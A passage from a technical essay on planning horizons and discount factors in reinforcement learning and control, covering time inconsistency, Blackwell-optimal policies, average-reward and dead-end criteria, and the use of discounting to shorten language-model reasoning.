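Suppose a planner with a five-step window predicts that it would take the growing prize at step 10 if it were still there. At steps 6 to 9, step 10 is within its window, so it waits for the larger prize. At step 5, the window ends at step 9, so waiting would seem to earn nothing and the planner takes the prize. By the same reasoning, it waits at steps 1 to 4. It therefore takes a prize of 5 at step 5 and earns 3.28, which is still less than 3.87 because predicting its own behaviour does not restore the missing discount.

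The starting assumption about step 10 was arbitrary. Taking the prize at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on is also an equilibrium, as is any pattern with gaps of five steps. The five equilibria yield 1, 1.8, 2.43, 2.92 and 3.28. Lattimore and Hutter found the same ambiguity in their example, where a two-step window gives two equilibria. They suggest that the first player could choose the equilibrium it prefers, which here means taking the prize at step 5.

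If the task has a last step, working backwards from it gives a single answer, but that answer can depend on a remote deadline. With a deadline at step 100, the planner would take the prize at steps 100, 95, 90 and so on down to 5. With a deadline at step 98, those steps run down to 3, so the planner takes a prize of 3 and earns 2.43. A deadline more than ninety steps away changes a decision the engineer meant to base on only five steps. Sophisticated planning can also require much of the computation that the short window was meant to avoid, because the planner has to work out its choices far beyond the window.

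A simpler remedy is precommitment, which Strotz illustrated with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast. The growing-prize planner could commit to its first five-step plan, which also earns 3.28, but it then could not change the plan in response to what it learns. Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities.

### When a moving horizon works well

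Suppose a robot has to stop at a mark 5 metres away. It can plan to move up to 1 metre per step, but its wheels slip, so it covers only 90 per cent of the planned distance. If it makes one five-step plan and carries it out without checking its position, it stops half a metre short. If it measures its position and replans after every step, it is also at 4.5 metres after five steps, but it then plans another half metre and reaches 4.95. One more correction brings it to within a centimetre of the mark.

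The robot's model is still wrong about the wheels, but each measurement stops the error from building up. Changing a plan in response to a measurement is not time inconsistency, because the measurement is new information. Some planners that ignore chance rely on replanning to recover from unexpected outcomes. Replanning towards a fixed end date also stops errors from building up, but a chemical plant or a power grid that runs indefinitely has no natural end date.

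For such systems, control theorists have identified conditions under which the long-run average cost of planning with a moving horizon approaches the best possible as the horizon grows. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) review these conditions in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*. The system again needs dissipativity and reachability, which help to give it the turnpike property. The controller must also be able to steer the system precisely near its best long-run behaviour, which must be to stay at a single steady state. Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer (2019), in *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints*, prove similar performance bounds for controllers that must also keep certain averages within limits. The growing prize fails the conditions because, without the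 discount, the planner's objective assigns no cost to staying where it is.

The requirement that the best behaviour be a single steady state matters even when waiting adds to the cost. Schwenkel and colleagues discuss a system with three states in which the best behaviour is a cycle. In the starting state, each step costs 1, whether the controller waits or moves to state A. Moving from A to B is free, and moving from B back to A costs 1.5, so the cycle costs an average of 0.75 per step. With a horizon of three steps, leaving at once costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, while waiting one step first costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because that plan ends just before the move from B back to A. The controller therefore waits, and it waits again each time it replans.

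The same happens at every odd horizon of three or more steps, because waiting always appears to save 0.5. A controller with a horizon of 1,001 steps never leaves the starting state and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, while a controller with a horizon of two steps leaves immediately and reaches the best cycle. An engineer who tested only even horizons would miss the problem.

One remedy is to carry out a full cycle of actions before replanning, but the engineer must know the length of the best cycle. Schwenkel and colleagues instead reduce the weights linearly from 1 at the first step to 1/H at the last, so where the plan ends matters less. With these weights, the three-step case has a cost of 1.5 for leaving at once and 1.67 for waiting first, so the controller leaves at once. They prove that, for systems that meet their dissipativity and controllability conditions, the average cost approaches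 the optimum as the horizon grows, even when the best behaviour is a cycle.

These weights are not time-consistent, but they also stop the planner from waiting forever for the growing prize. With weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the planner first plans to take a prize of 3. That plan changes as the window moves, but once the prize reaches 4, taking it and waiting one more step score the same, and at 5 taking it scores higher. The planner therefore earns 2.92 if it breaks the tie by taking the prize, or 3.28 if it waits.

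## Discount factors chosen to make endless tasks tractable

With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner handled the growing prize correctly because the designer also discounted by 0.9. In many endless tasks, the designer doesn't value later rewards any less. For example, a controller that cools a data centre should work as well next month as it does today. The engineer will usually still set γ below 1 to make the calculation manageable, but the choice of γ can also change which policy comes out best.

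### What discounting makes easier

Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 at every step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total reward, so comparing totals cannot show which is better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 10 and the second is worth 20.

Discounting also guarantees that value iteration converges. This method starts with a guess at the value of every state, puts the guess into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, and uses the result as the next guess. Suppose the first guess is wrong by at most e in any state. The next guess is wrong by at most γe, because the equation multiplies the next state's value by γ, and neither averaging over outcomes nor picking the best action can increase the largest error. After k repetitions, the error is at most γᵏe.

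Without discounting, the value estimates for a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step grow without limit as they are updated (1, 2, 3 and so on). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy wrote in 2002 that researchers often use a γ very close to 1 as a substitute for the average reward per step, partly because only in discounted problems is each update sure to shrink the error in the estimates.

### A world that might end at every step

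Maximizing discounted reward is the same as maximizing undiscounted reward in a world that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. To see why, number the steps from 0, and suppose that the chance of ending is the same whatever the agent does and that no reward follows the end. The agent receives the reward of step t only if the world has survived t chances to end, which has probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

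E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

which is the discounted objective. Every policy gets the same score in both worlds, so the same policies are best.

A controller that makes one decision per second with γ = 0.99 plans as if the task had a 1 per cent chance of ending each second. Under that assumption, the chance of the task lasting ten minutes is about 0.24 per cent.

The world lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is called the effective horizon. The table shows how it grows with γ. The last column gives the number of sweeps value iteration needs, starting from zero, to come within 0.01 of the correct value when the reward is 1 at every step.

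| γ | Effective horizon | Weight 100 steps away | Weight 500 steps away | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻²³ | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 11,508 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 138,149 |

Suppose an action saves 10 now but causes 1,000 in damage 500 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the planner discounts the damage to 6.6 and takes the action, but with γ = 0.999 it discounts the damage to 606 and does not take it.

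The effective horizon is measured in steps, not seconds. If an engineer speeds up a controller from one to ten decisions per second and leaves γ at 0.99, the horizon falls from 100 seconds to 10. To keep it at 100 seconds, the engineer has to raise γ to about 0.999.

### Two choices that depend on γ

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an endless task with a single decision. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 "after five time steps". Suppose both routes take equally long to return to the starting point, so we can compare them over a single pass. If the delayed reward comes five steps after the immediate one would, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 2γ⁵, so going right is better only when the discount factor γ is above 2^(−1/5), or about 0.871. If the delayed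 reward instead comes on the fifth step, counting the first action as step one, the delay is four steps and the threshold is about 0.841.

With a five-step delay and γ = 0.85, going right scores 0.89, so the planner goes left on every pass and earns half of what it could. Its effective horizon is 6.7 steps, longer than the delay, so an engineer who checked only that the reward fell within that horizon would miss the problem.

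The two routes can also differ in length. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, gives the example of a robot that can serve a printer or deliver mail. A printer round takes five steps and pays 5 at the end, while a mail round takes ten steps and pays 20 at the end. (The paper's text prints the mail reward as 10, but its stated average of 2 per step and its threshold both require 20.)

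In ten steps, the robot can complete either two printer rounds, for a discounted reward of 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹, or one mail round, for 20γ⁹. The mail round is better if 15γ⁹ > 5γ⁴, or γ > 3^(−1/5) ≈ 0.803. Below that threshold, the robot serves the printer and earns an average of 1 per step instead of 2. Comparing just one round of each would give a threshold of 0.758, which is too low because it leaves out the second printer round.

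### Blackwell-optimal policies

In both examples, the planner makes the same choice for every γ above the threshold. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

The proof relies on a fixed policy's discounted value being a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross only finitely many times. The planner needs to compare only finitely many policies, those that always take the same action in the same state. So there must be a last crossing, and the same policy stays best for every γ above it. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the argument also divides the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

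Raising γ can make the planner's choice worse. Suppose an agent can refuse an offer and get nothing, or accept it and get 2 now, −8 at the next step and 7 at the step after that. Accepting earns a total of 1 before discounting. At γ = 0.3, the offer scores 0.23 and the planner accepts. At γ = 0.5, it scores −0.25 and the planner refuses, and it accepts again only when γ exceeds 0.773. Dewanto and Gallagher credit a 1966 paper by Richard Smallwood with the observation that one policy can be optimal in several separate intervals of γ.

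Each problem has its own threshold, and no single γ is high enough for all of them. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 2 that arrives 693 steps late scores slightly less than a reward of 1 now. For any other γ below 1, a long enough delay has the same effect. (If an attempt can fail for good, γ also affects how much chance of success the planner gives up for speed, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows.)

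The threshold is hard to find even when the engineer knows the model exactly. Dewanto and Gallagher estimated it at about 0.83 for a small grid-navigation task. When they trained agents on the task with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, a γ below the threshold led to worse policies and a γ far above it slowed learning. The threshold also changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function, so an engineer cannot safely reuse a value that worked on a similar problem.

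### How close to 1 is close enough?

Mathematicians have calculated values of γ that are guaranteed to be high enough. They assume that the problem has n states, rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. If M = 1, the problem is deterministic, so every action has only one possible outcome. The results cover games in which two players control different states, and an MDP is the one-player case.

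Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, prove separate bounds for the two kinds of problem. Let γ* be the threshold, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then

deterministic: 1/(1 − γ*) ≤ 24W · C(2n, n)

with chance: 1/(1 − γ*) ≤ nW(2M)²ⁿ⁻¹ · C(2n − 1, k) / 2ᵏ⁻²

where k is 2n/3 rounded down. The left-hand side is the effective horizon at the threshold.

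Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improve on these with a bound that holds for both kinds of problem:

γ*/(1 − γ*) ≤ 4WMⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, m)

Here m is (n + 1)/2 rounded down, and the left-hand side is the effective horizon minus one step. For ten states and rewards up to 10, the bounds give these effective horizons:

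| | Deterministic | With chance, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 bound | 44 million steps | 9 × 10²⁹ steps |
| 2026 bound | 18,481 steps | 18 trillion steps |

The figures for problems with chance are enormous, but part of this is unavoidable, since Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem whose threshold is nearly as extreme. In a ten-state version, restated here with rewards, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −19 to attempt to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The attempt must pass nine successive stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. An attempt therefore succeeds one time in a billion. (Adding 9 to every reward puts the rewards between −10 and 10 without changing any decision.) A discounted planner makes the attempt only if its effective horizon exceeds about 19 billion steps.

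Deterministic problems cannot have thresholds this extreme when they have many states. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the required horizon grows no faster than e^(c√n log n), where c is a constant. They also prove that, for infinitely many n, some deterministic problem requires a horizon of at least e^(c′(n log n)^(1/3)), where c′ is another constant. Their theorems prove the √n rate only for deterministic problems, although their introduction states it without that restriction. Their own example with chance exceeds that rate, because its horizon grows like Mⁿ⁻¹. They also correct another of the 2025 bounds, which relied on a number theory theorem that had been published without a necessary condition. The 2025 figures in the table do not depend on that theorem.

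These guarantees have little practical use for larger problems. Gaubert and colleagues note that the computing time of the best available methods grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Engineers therefore usually use a much lower γ, which can even help when the planner has learned its model from little data.

### When no policy is best everywhere

For any fixed γ, a single policy can have the highest discounted value in every state, but only if the planner can choose an action for each state separately. Large problems have too many states for that, so programs use function approximation, which represents the policy with a neural network or another formula that has too few parameters to express every policy.

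Suppose a cleaning machine alternates between rooms A and B, but its sensors cannot tell them apart, so it has to do the same thing in both. Sweeping earns 1 in room A and nothing in room B. Mopping earns 1.5 in room B and nothing in room A. With γ = 0.5, the two policies have these values:

| Policy | Value starting in A | Value starting in B | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
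| Mop | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

Sweeping is better from room A and mopping is better from room B, so neither is best from both rooms. No random mix of the two is best from both rooms either, because a higher chance of sweeping raises the value from A and lowers it from B.

Naik and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation in endless tasks with function approximation. A discounted optimum is normally defined as a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state. If no available policy meets this requirement, the definition does not determine which one the program should look for. They conclude that discounted control in such tasks is not an optimization problem, because it has no single number to maximize.

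One way to give each policy a single score is to average its discounted values over states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. The machine spends half its time in each room, so sweeping scores 1 and mopping scores 1.5. Multiplying these scores by 1 − γ, which is 0.5 here, gives the average rewards in the last column. Naik and colleagues explain that the same relationship holds for every γ below 1, so this objective ranks policies by average reward whatever the discount factor.

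But ordinary discounted methods do not maximize that objective. Q-learning, for example, is designed to pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state. In the two-choice task with a five-step delay and γ = 0.85, that means going left.

Naik and colleagues' conclusion is too strong, because a designer can give each policy a single score, its expected discounted reward from the state where the task starts. Dewanto and Gallagher list this score as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters to raise its score. In the cleaning example, sweeping is best if the machine starts in room A, and mopping is best if it starts in room B.

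Naik and colleagues object that this objective gives "undue importance" to the early part of an endless task. A machine that starts in A and sweeps forever earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.75 to get its first reward one step sooner. This is a good reason to reject the objective for such tasks, but it does not show that the objective is undefined.

The objection also disappears if the task really does discount. If the machine had an even chance of breaking down for good after each step, sweeping would be the right choice from room A. Money has a real discount too, since at 5 per cent interest a payment due in a year is worth 1/1.05 of the same payment today, which corresponds to a yearly γ of about 0.952. (Some theorists also derive discounting from axioms about preferences.)

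Dewanto and Gallagher add that a single γ can misrepresent a real risk of termination if that risk depends on the agent's actions. Suppose driving fast raises a robot's chance of a fatal crash from 1 to 5 per cent per trip. With γ fixed at 0.99, the planner treats both speeds as equally safe. The engineer should instead model the crash as a state the robot cannot leave.

### Average reward and one-off events

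For tasks without a real discount, Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing the average reward per step over an ever longer run:

g = lim E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T₋₁₎ ] / T as T grows without limit

Under the average-reward objective, the mail round averages 2 and the printer round averages 1, so the robot delivers the mail and nobody has to choose γ. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) accepts Naik and colleagues' argument and also favours this objective for endless tasks. It adds that raising γ towards 1 works particularly well when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

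A high γ can make those differences hard to see. Schneckenreither explains that a discounted value is the sum of an average-reward term, g/(1 − γ), a bias term, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between a loop with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another with rewards 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. With γ = 0.99, always taking the first loop is worth 100.502, while taking the second loop once and then switching to the first is worth 100.482. The average-reward term makes up 100 of each value, so an error of 0.1 per cent in the learned values could hide the difference.

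Average reward also has computational drawbacks. Dewanto and Gallagher note that basic value iteration may not converge and that the right algorithm depends on the structure of the problem. To choose one, the engineer needs to know whether every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, or whether some policies can end up in one of several such sets.

Average reward is also unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. Suppose a factory can start up in two ways, one of which destroys a machine worth a million. If the factory earns the same amount per day afterwards, both ways have the same average reward. A finite delay in reaching a rewarding state doesn't change the average either. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example in which discounting distinguishes two policies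 by how long they take to reach such a state.

The delivery robot at the depot makes one delivery and then earns nothing forever, so the ramp and the stairs both have an average reward of 0.

Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the repetition of such tasks by adding a step that returns the agent to the start. Suppose the robot takes one step to return to the depot for another parcel, and someone frees it at once if it gets stuck. Taking the stairs then earns 8 every two steps, or 4 per step. Taking the ramp earns 8.5 every 3.5 steps on average, or about 2.4 per step. The robot now takes the stairs, although the ramp earns more per parcel. This is right if another parcel is always waiting, but not if the robot has only one to deliver.

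Another remedy is to use the bias to choose between policies with the same average. The bias measures how far a policy's total reward runs ahead of what its long-run average would give. In the loop that pays 2, 0, 2, 0, the average is 1, so the running surplus alternates between 1 and 0 and the bias is 0.5, compared with −0.5 for the other loop. Schneckenreither's algorithm estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it before comparing actions. It first compares them with a γ at or near 1, then uses a lower γ to break ties. With γ = 0.8 and the average subtracted, the two first moves in the loop example score about 0.56 and 0.16, which are much easier to tell apart.

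A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, then the highest bias among policies with that average, and so on until no ties remain. The average comes first, so a tiny permanent gain outweighs any one-off loss. This is why the Blackwell-optimal policy in the ten-state problem keeps giving up 19 units of reward for a one-in-a-billion chance of earning 1 per step. At one step per second, success takes about 35 years on average, and the agent then needs another 600 years to make up the lost reward. If the designer expects the machine to run for twenty years, a γ with an effective horizon of twenty years is far below the Blackwell threshold and correctly leads the planner to refuse the gamble.

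## Discounting when success is uncertain

The agent in the ten-state problem can try again after every failure, so it is certain to succeed eventually, but many tasks allow only one attempt. If success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected undiscounted reward is the probability of success, and speed has no effect on it. A discount makes earlier success worth more, so γ determines how much chance of success the planner will give up to finish sooner.

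Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.90 at step 10, and policy B succeeds with probability 0.99 at step 30. If the first action is step 1, the reward comes after 9 steps of delay under A and 29 under B:

value of A = 0.90 γ⁹

value of B = 0.99 γ²⁹

B scores higher than A only if γ²⁰ exceeds 0.90/0.99, so γ must be above about 0.995. With γ = 0.99, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.74, so the planner chooses A. If the designer cares only about success, this choice has a planning loss of 0.09. The planner would choose A even if B were certain to succeed, because a certain reward at step 30 would score only 0.75.

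The effective horizon at the switching point is 210 steps, seven times as long as B takes, so here too the horizon can be longer than the delay and still be too short.

### Why a high γ puts success first

Ayoub and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximation that makes this trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability of success, τ the step at which a successful run ends, and L the average of τ over successful runs. Failed runs earn nothing, so the value of a policy is p times the average of γ^(τ−1) over successful runs. When γ is close to 1, each step of delay removes roughly the same amount, 1 − γ, so γ^(τ−1) is about 1 − (1 − γ)(τ − 1). Averaging over successful runs gives

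value ≈ p [ 1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1) ]

If no run can last longer than H steps, the error is at most (H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)²/2. For A and B with γ = 0.999, the formula gives 0.892 and 0.961, compared with exact values of 0.892 and 0.962. For runs of up to 2,048 steps, the same γ gives an error bound of about 2, which is useless because no value can exceed 1.

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, but the difference between two policies' success probabilities stays the same. Once γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher p has the higher value however long it takes, and length matters only when p is equal. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest available probability of success and, among policies that share it, the shortest average successful run. Their proof also holds when the choice is restricted to a finite set of policies. They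 score each policy by its average value over the possible starting states, which avoids the cleaning machine's problem.

The smaller the gap between A's and B's probabilities of success, the closer γ must be to 1 for the planner to choose B. If A succeeded with probability 0.990 and B with 0.991, γ would have to exceed 0.99995.

The formula leaves out the length of failed runs. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. The first takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, while the second always takes 12. Discounting favours the first policy, but a small cost per step favours the second, because its runs average 12 steps instead of 55. Both methods put success first if the discounting and the cost are small enough, but they can break ties differently. Ayoub and colleagues nevertheless describe a small cost per step as equivalent to discounting in such tasks.

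### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub and colleagues applied discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics question. Each step is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting.

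They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. They also trained Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B on part of the DeepScaleR collection and tested them on four other sets. The table shows eight of the twelve comparisons, with average length in tokens.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Length without | Length with |
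|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

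Across the twelve comparisons, responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in nine and rose by 5 to 10 points in the other three. The theory does not predict these gains, because discounting cannot raise the highest success rate a model could reach. If the gains are real, training without a discount must have fallen short of that rate. They may also be partly chance, since one of them, Phi-4's rise from 14.0 to 19.3 per cent on the AIME 2025 contest, amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers out of 30.

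How Ayoub and colleagues chose γ also helps explain why accuracy held up. They tried several values for each model and, from those that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, picked the one that gave the shortest responses. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed for each model, but they don't show that every value near 1 is safe. Their theory gives a general bound on how high γ must be, but like the earlier bounds, it is too high to use when there are many states, and a language model has a state for every possible text.

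At these lengths, small changes in γ greatly change how much accuracy the discounted objective trades for shorter responses. Under this objective, cutting Qwen2.5 7B's responses from 218 to 170 tokens would justify losing about 4 percentage points of accuracy at γ = 0.999, but only about 0.4 points at γ = 0.9999. When Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, stronger discounting reliably shortened responses but could lower accuracy.

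Training can also cause errors that the objective does not explain. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. A perfect maximizer would not make these errors, because dropping a zero avoids a discount of a fraction of a per cent but loses the whole reward. Training apparently taught the model to be brief in general, even where brevity was harmful. Ayoub and colleagues also penalized large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

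Other developers have built the same preference into training in different ways. Moonshot AI's research agent, *Kimi-Researcher*, uses ordinary discounting, but only on correct runs. If a correct run takes T steps and earns reward r, step i receives r × γ^(T−i), so early steps get less credit in longer runs. If failures earn a negative reward, discounting them too would make a late failure better than an early one.

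*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) lowers the reward for correct responses that are longer than the average correct response to the same question and raises it for shorter ones. The effect is stronger on easy questions. Wrong answers receive no length penalty unless they exceed the maximum length. The method measures length in standard deviations, so the tradeoff between tokens and success is not fixed. If all the correct responses to a question are nearly the same length, a difference of a few tokens can change the reward as much as a difference of hundreds would on a question where lengths vary more.

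*ExpThink* (2026), a third method, reduces the reward for answers that are correct but too long. The paper reports that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving these answers no reward made responses very short and hurt accuracy, since a long correct answer then got no more reward than a wrong one. Raising their reward to 0.3 recovered only part of the lost accuracy. At 0.7, accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher on most tests than with the method's normal setting, but responses were over 50 per cent longer.

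The trade-off depends on both the reward and how training rescales it. GRPO normally divides each response's score by the spread of scores for that question, which gives easy and hard questions similar influence. When *ExpThink* used this standard rescaling, accuracy stayed about the same but responses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

### When every policy can fail

Planning researchers often describe tasks by costs instead of rewards. In a stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost, and the planner looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. This normally requires a policy that is certain to reach the goal. If every policy risks entering a dead end, where costs continue forever, then every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner cannot rank them by expected cost. Some planners overlook dead ends, but one that accounts for them needs a different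 criterion.

One option is to put a finite penalty, D, on failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of a person flying to a concert in another city. A cheap flight with a connection might arrive too late, while a private jet would almost certainly arrive on time. But missing the concert only wastes the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

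Charging a penalty D only at dead ends can make a state score worse than a dead end even though the agent could still reach the goal from it. Suppose a state's only action costs 0.01 × (D + 1) and reaches the goal with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is D + 0.01, while a dead end costs D. Raising D does not help, because such a state can exist for any D. Kolobov and colleagues instead let the planner give up in any state and incur the penalty D, so no state has an expected cost above D.

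Suppose each step costs 1 and failed runs last as long as successful ones. Policy A then costs 10 + 0.10D and policy B costs 30 + 0.01D. The planner gives up at once if D is below about 11, chooses A if D is between 11 and 222, and chooses B if D is above 222. The discounted planner switches at an effective horizon of 210 steps, which is close to 222. Both numbers are roughly how many steps the planner would accept to turn a certain failure into a certain success.

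The penalty influences the planner's chance of success only by changing which action has the lowest expected cost. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of D = 4 for failure, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may choose either.

Another option is to maximize the probability of success first and use cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues recommend this when failure is too serious to trade off against cost, as it is for climbers on Mount Everest. This rule chooses B over A, and would do so even if B took a million steps.

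*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives the example of someone at home at 11 a.m. who has to reach the airport by 11 p.m. The probability of success is 0.999 if the person leaves immediately and 0.998 if they leave two hours later. Under the success-first rule, the person leaves immediately, however large the penalty for the extra wait.

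*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) describes a more extreme case. A person can swim across a river above a waterfall or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each stroke has an 80 per cent chance of moving the swimmer forward. If it fails, the current carries them one metre downstream. If the crossing takes four successful strokes and starts 20 metres above the waterfall, the chance of drowning is about one in 100 billion, but the success-first rule still chooses the bridge.

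A large enough penalty D also makes a planner put success first, but the planner can break ties differently from the success-first rule of Kolobov and colleagues. It counts the cost of failed runs, whereas their rule counts only the cost of successful ones. Their claim that the two criteria select exactly the same policies above some threshold is therefore too strong. Freire and Delgado prove that the tie-breaks agree when success is certain. They also prove that no single penalty is high enough for every problem, just as no single γ is.

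In practice, a rough guess at D can be enough. Kolobov and colleagues tested both planners on 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. With D = 500, the penalty planner found a policy optimal under both criteria on every problem, and did so at least ten times faster than the success-first planner.

### A utility function that states the trade-off

GUBS, which stands for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, is Freire and Delgado's alternative. It gives each run a utility based on its total cost C and on whether it reached the goal:

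U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

The function u falls as cost rises but stays between fixed limits. If K is larger than the distance between those limits, any successful run has higher utility than any failed one, whatever their costs. The planner maximizes expected utility, so it can still accept a slightly lower chance of success if the reduction in cost is large enough.

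Suppose u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which falls from 1 towards 0, each step costs 1, and a failed run keeps incurring costs forever. A then scores 0.90 × (K + 0.368) and B scores 0.99 × (K + 0.050). The planner chooses A if K is below about 3.1 and B if K is higher. With K = 2, the planner ranks every success above every failure but still chooses A.

The designer can also limit the trade-off without knowing the costs. Freire and Delgado prove that, when u ranges from 0 to 1, a policy can beat one with a higher chance of success only if its own chance is more than K/(K + 1) times the other's. A's chance of success is 10/11 of B's, so any K of 10 or more guarantees that the planner chooses B, whatever their costs. In the airport example, K = 499 guarantees that the chosen policy's chance of success is at least 99.8 per cent of the best available. This allows the later departure if waiting at the airport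 is costly enough, but rules out staying at home. Crispino and colleagues note that only GUBS and one other trade-off criterion, α-MCMP, are known to let the designer set such a minimum in advance for every problem.

GUBS does not always give a better trade-off between success and cost than a penalty or a discount. Freire and Delgado compared the three on a simulated river 5 cells wide and 100 long. When the current carried the swimmer downstream on 40 or 60 per cent of strokes, all three gave similar trade-offs. At 80 per cent, GUBS gave a lower chance of success than the others for the same cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion in u, but the function they used, e^(−0.1C), favours gambles on cost. An even chance of costing 0 or 20 scores 0.57, while a certain cost of 10 scores 0.37. Functions that fell more slowly with cost gave better results.

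The best GUBS policy can also depend on how many steps the agent has already taken. With K = 2, the planner chooses A at the start, but it chooses B if it faces the same choice after 5 steps. By then u has fallen, so saving 20 steps adds less utility, while success still adds an extra 2. The planner can include this switch in its first plan, so the switch is not time inconsistency.

To do so, the planner has to treat the accumulated cost as part of the state, which greatly increases the number of states. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* presents an exact algorithm for such problems, but the algorithm computes the whole policy before the agent acts. Crispino and colleagues adapted UCT to choose one action at a time, using the average GUBS utility of simulated runs. Their planner was faster than the exact methods on some problems, but its choices are only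 approximately optimal.

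## Why a shorter horizon can do better when the model is learned

GUBS and the other criteria for uncertain success assume that the planner knows the true probabilities. Engineers often have to estimate them from data, and a planner can then score higher on the designer's objective by using a shorter horizon than the designer's.

Suppose a robot can take route A, which gives an immediate reward of 0.6, or route B, which gives 0.5. Each route then leads with equal probability to a good site, where the reward is 1, or a bad site, where it is 0, and the task ends. The designer doesn't discount, so A is better by 0.1. But the robot learned its model from only five trials of each route. If A reached the good site in two trials and B in three, the estimated return is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for A and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for B, so the planner picks B.

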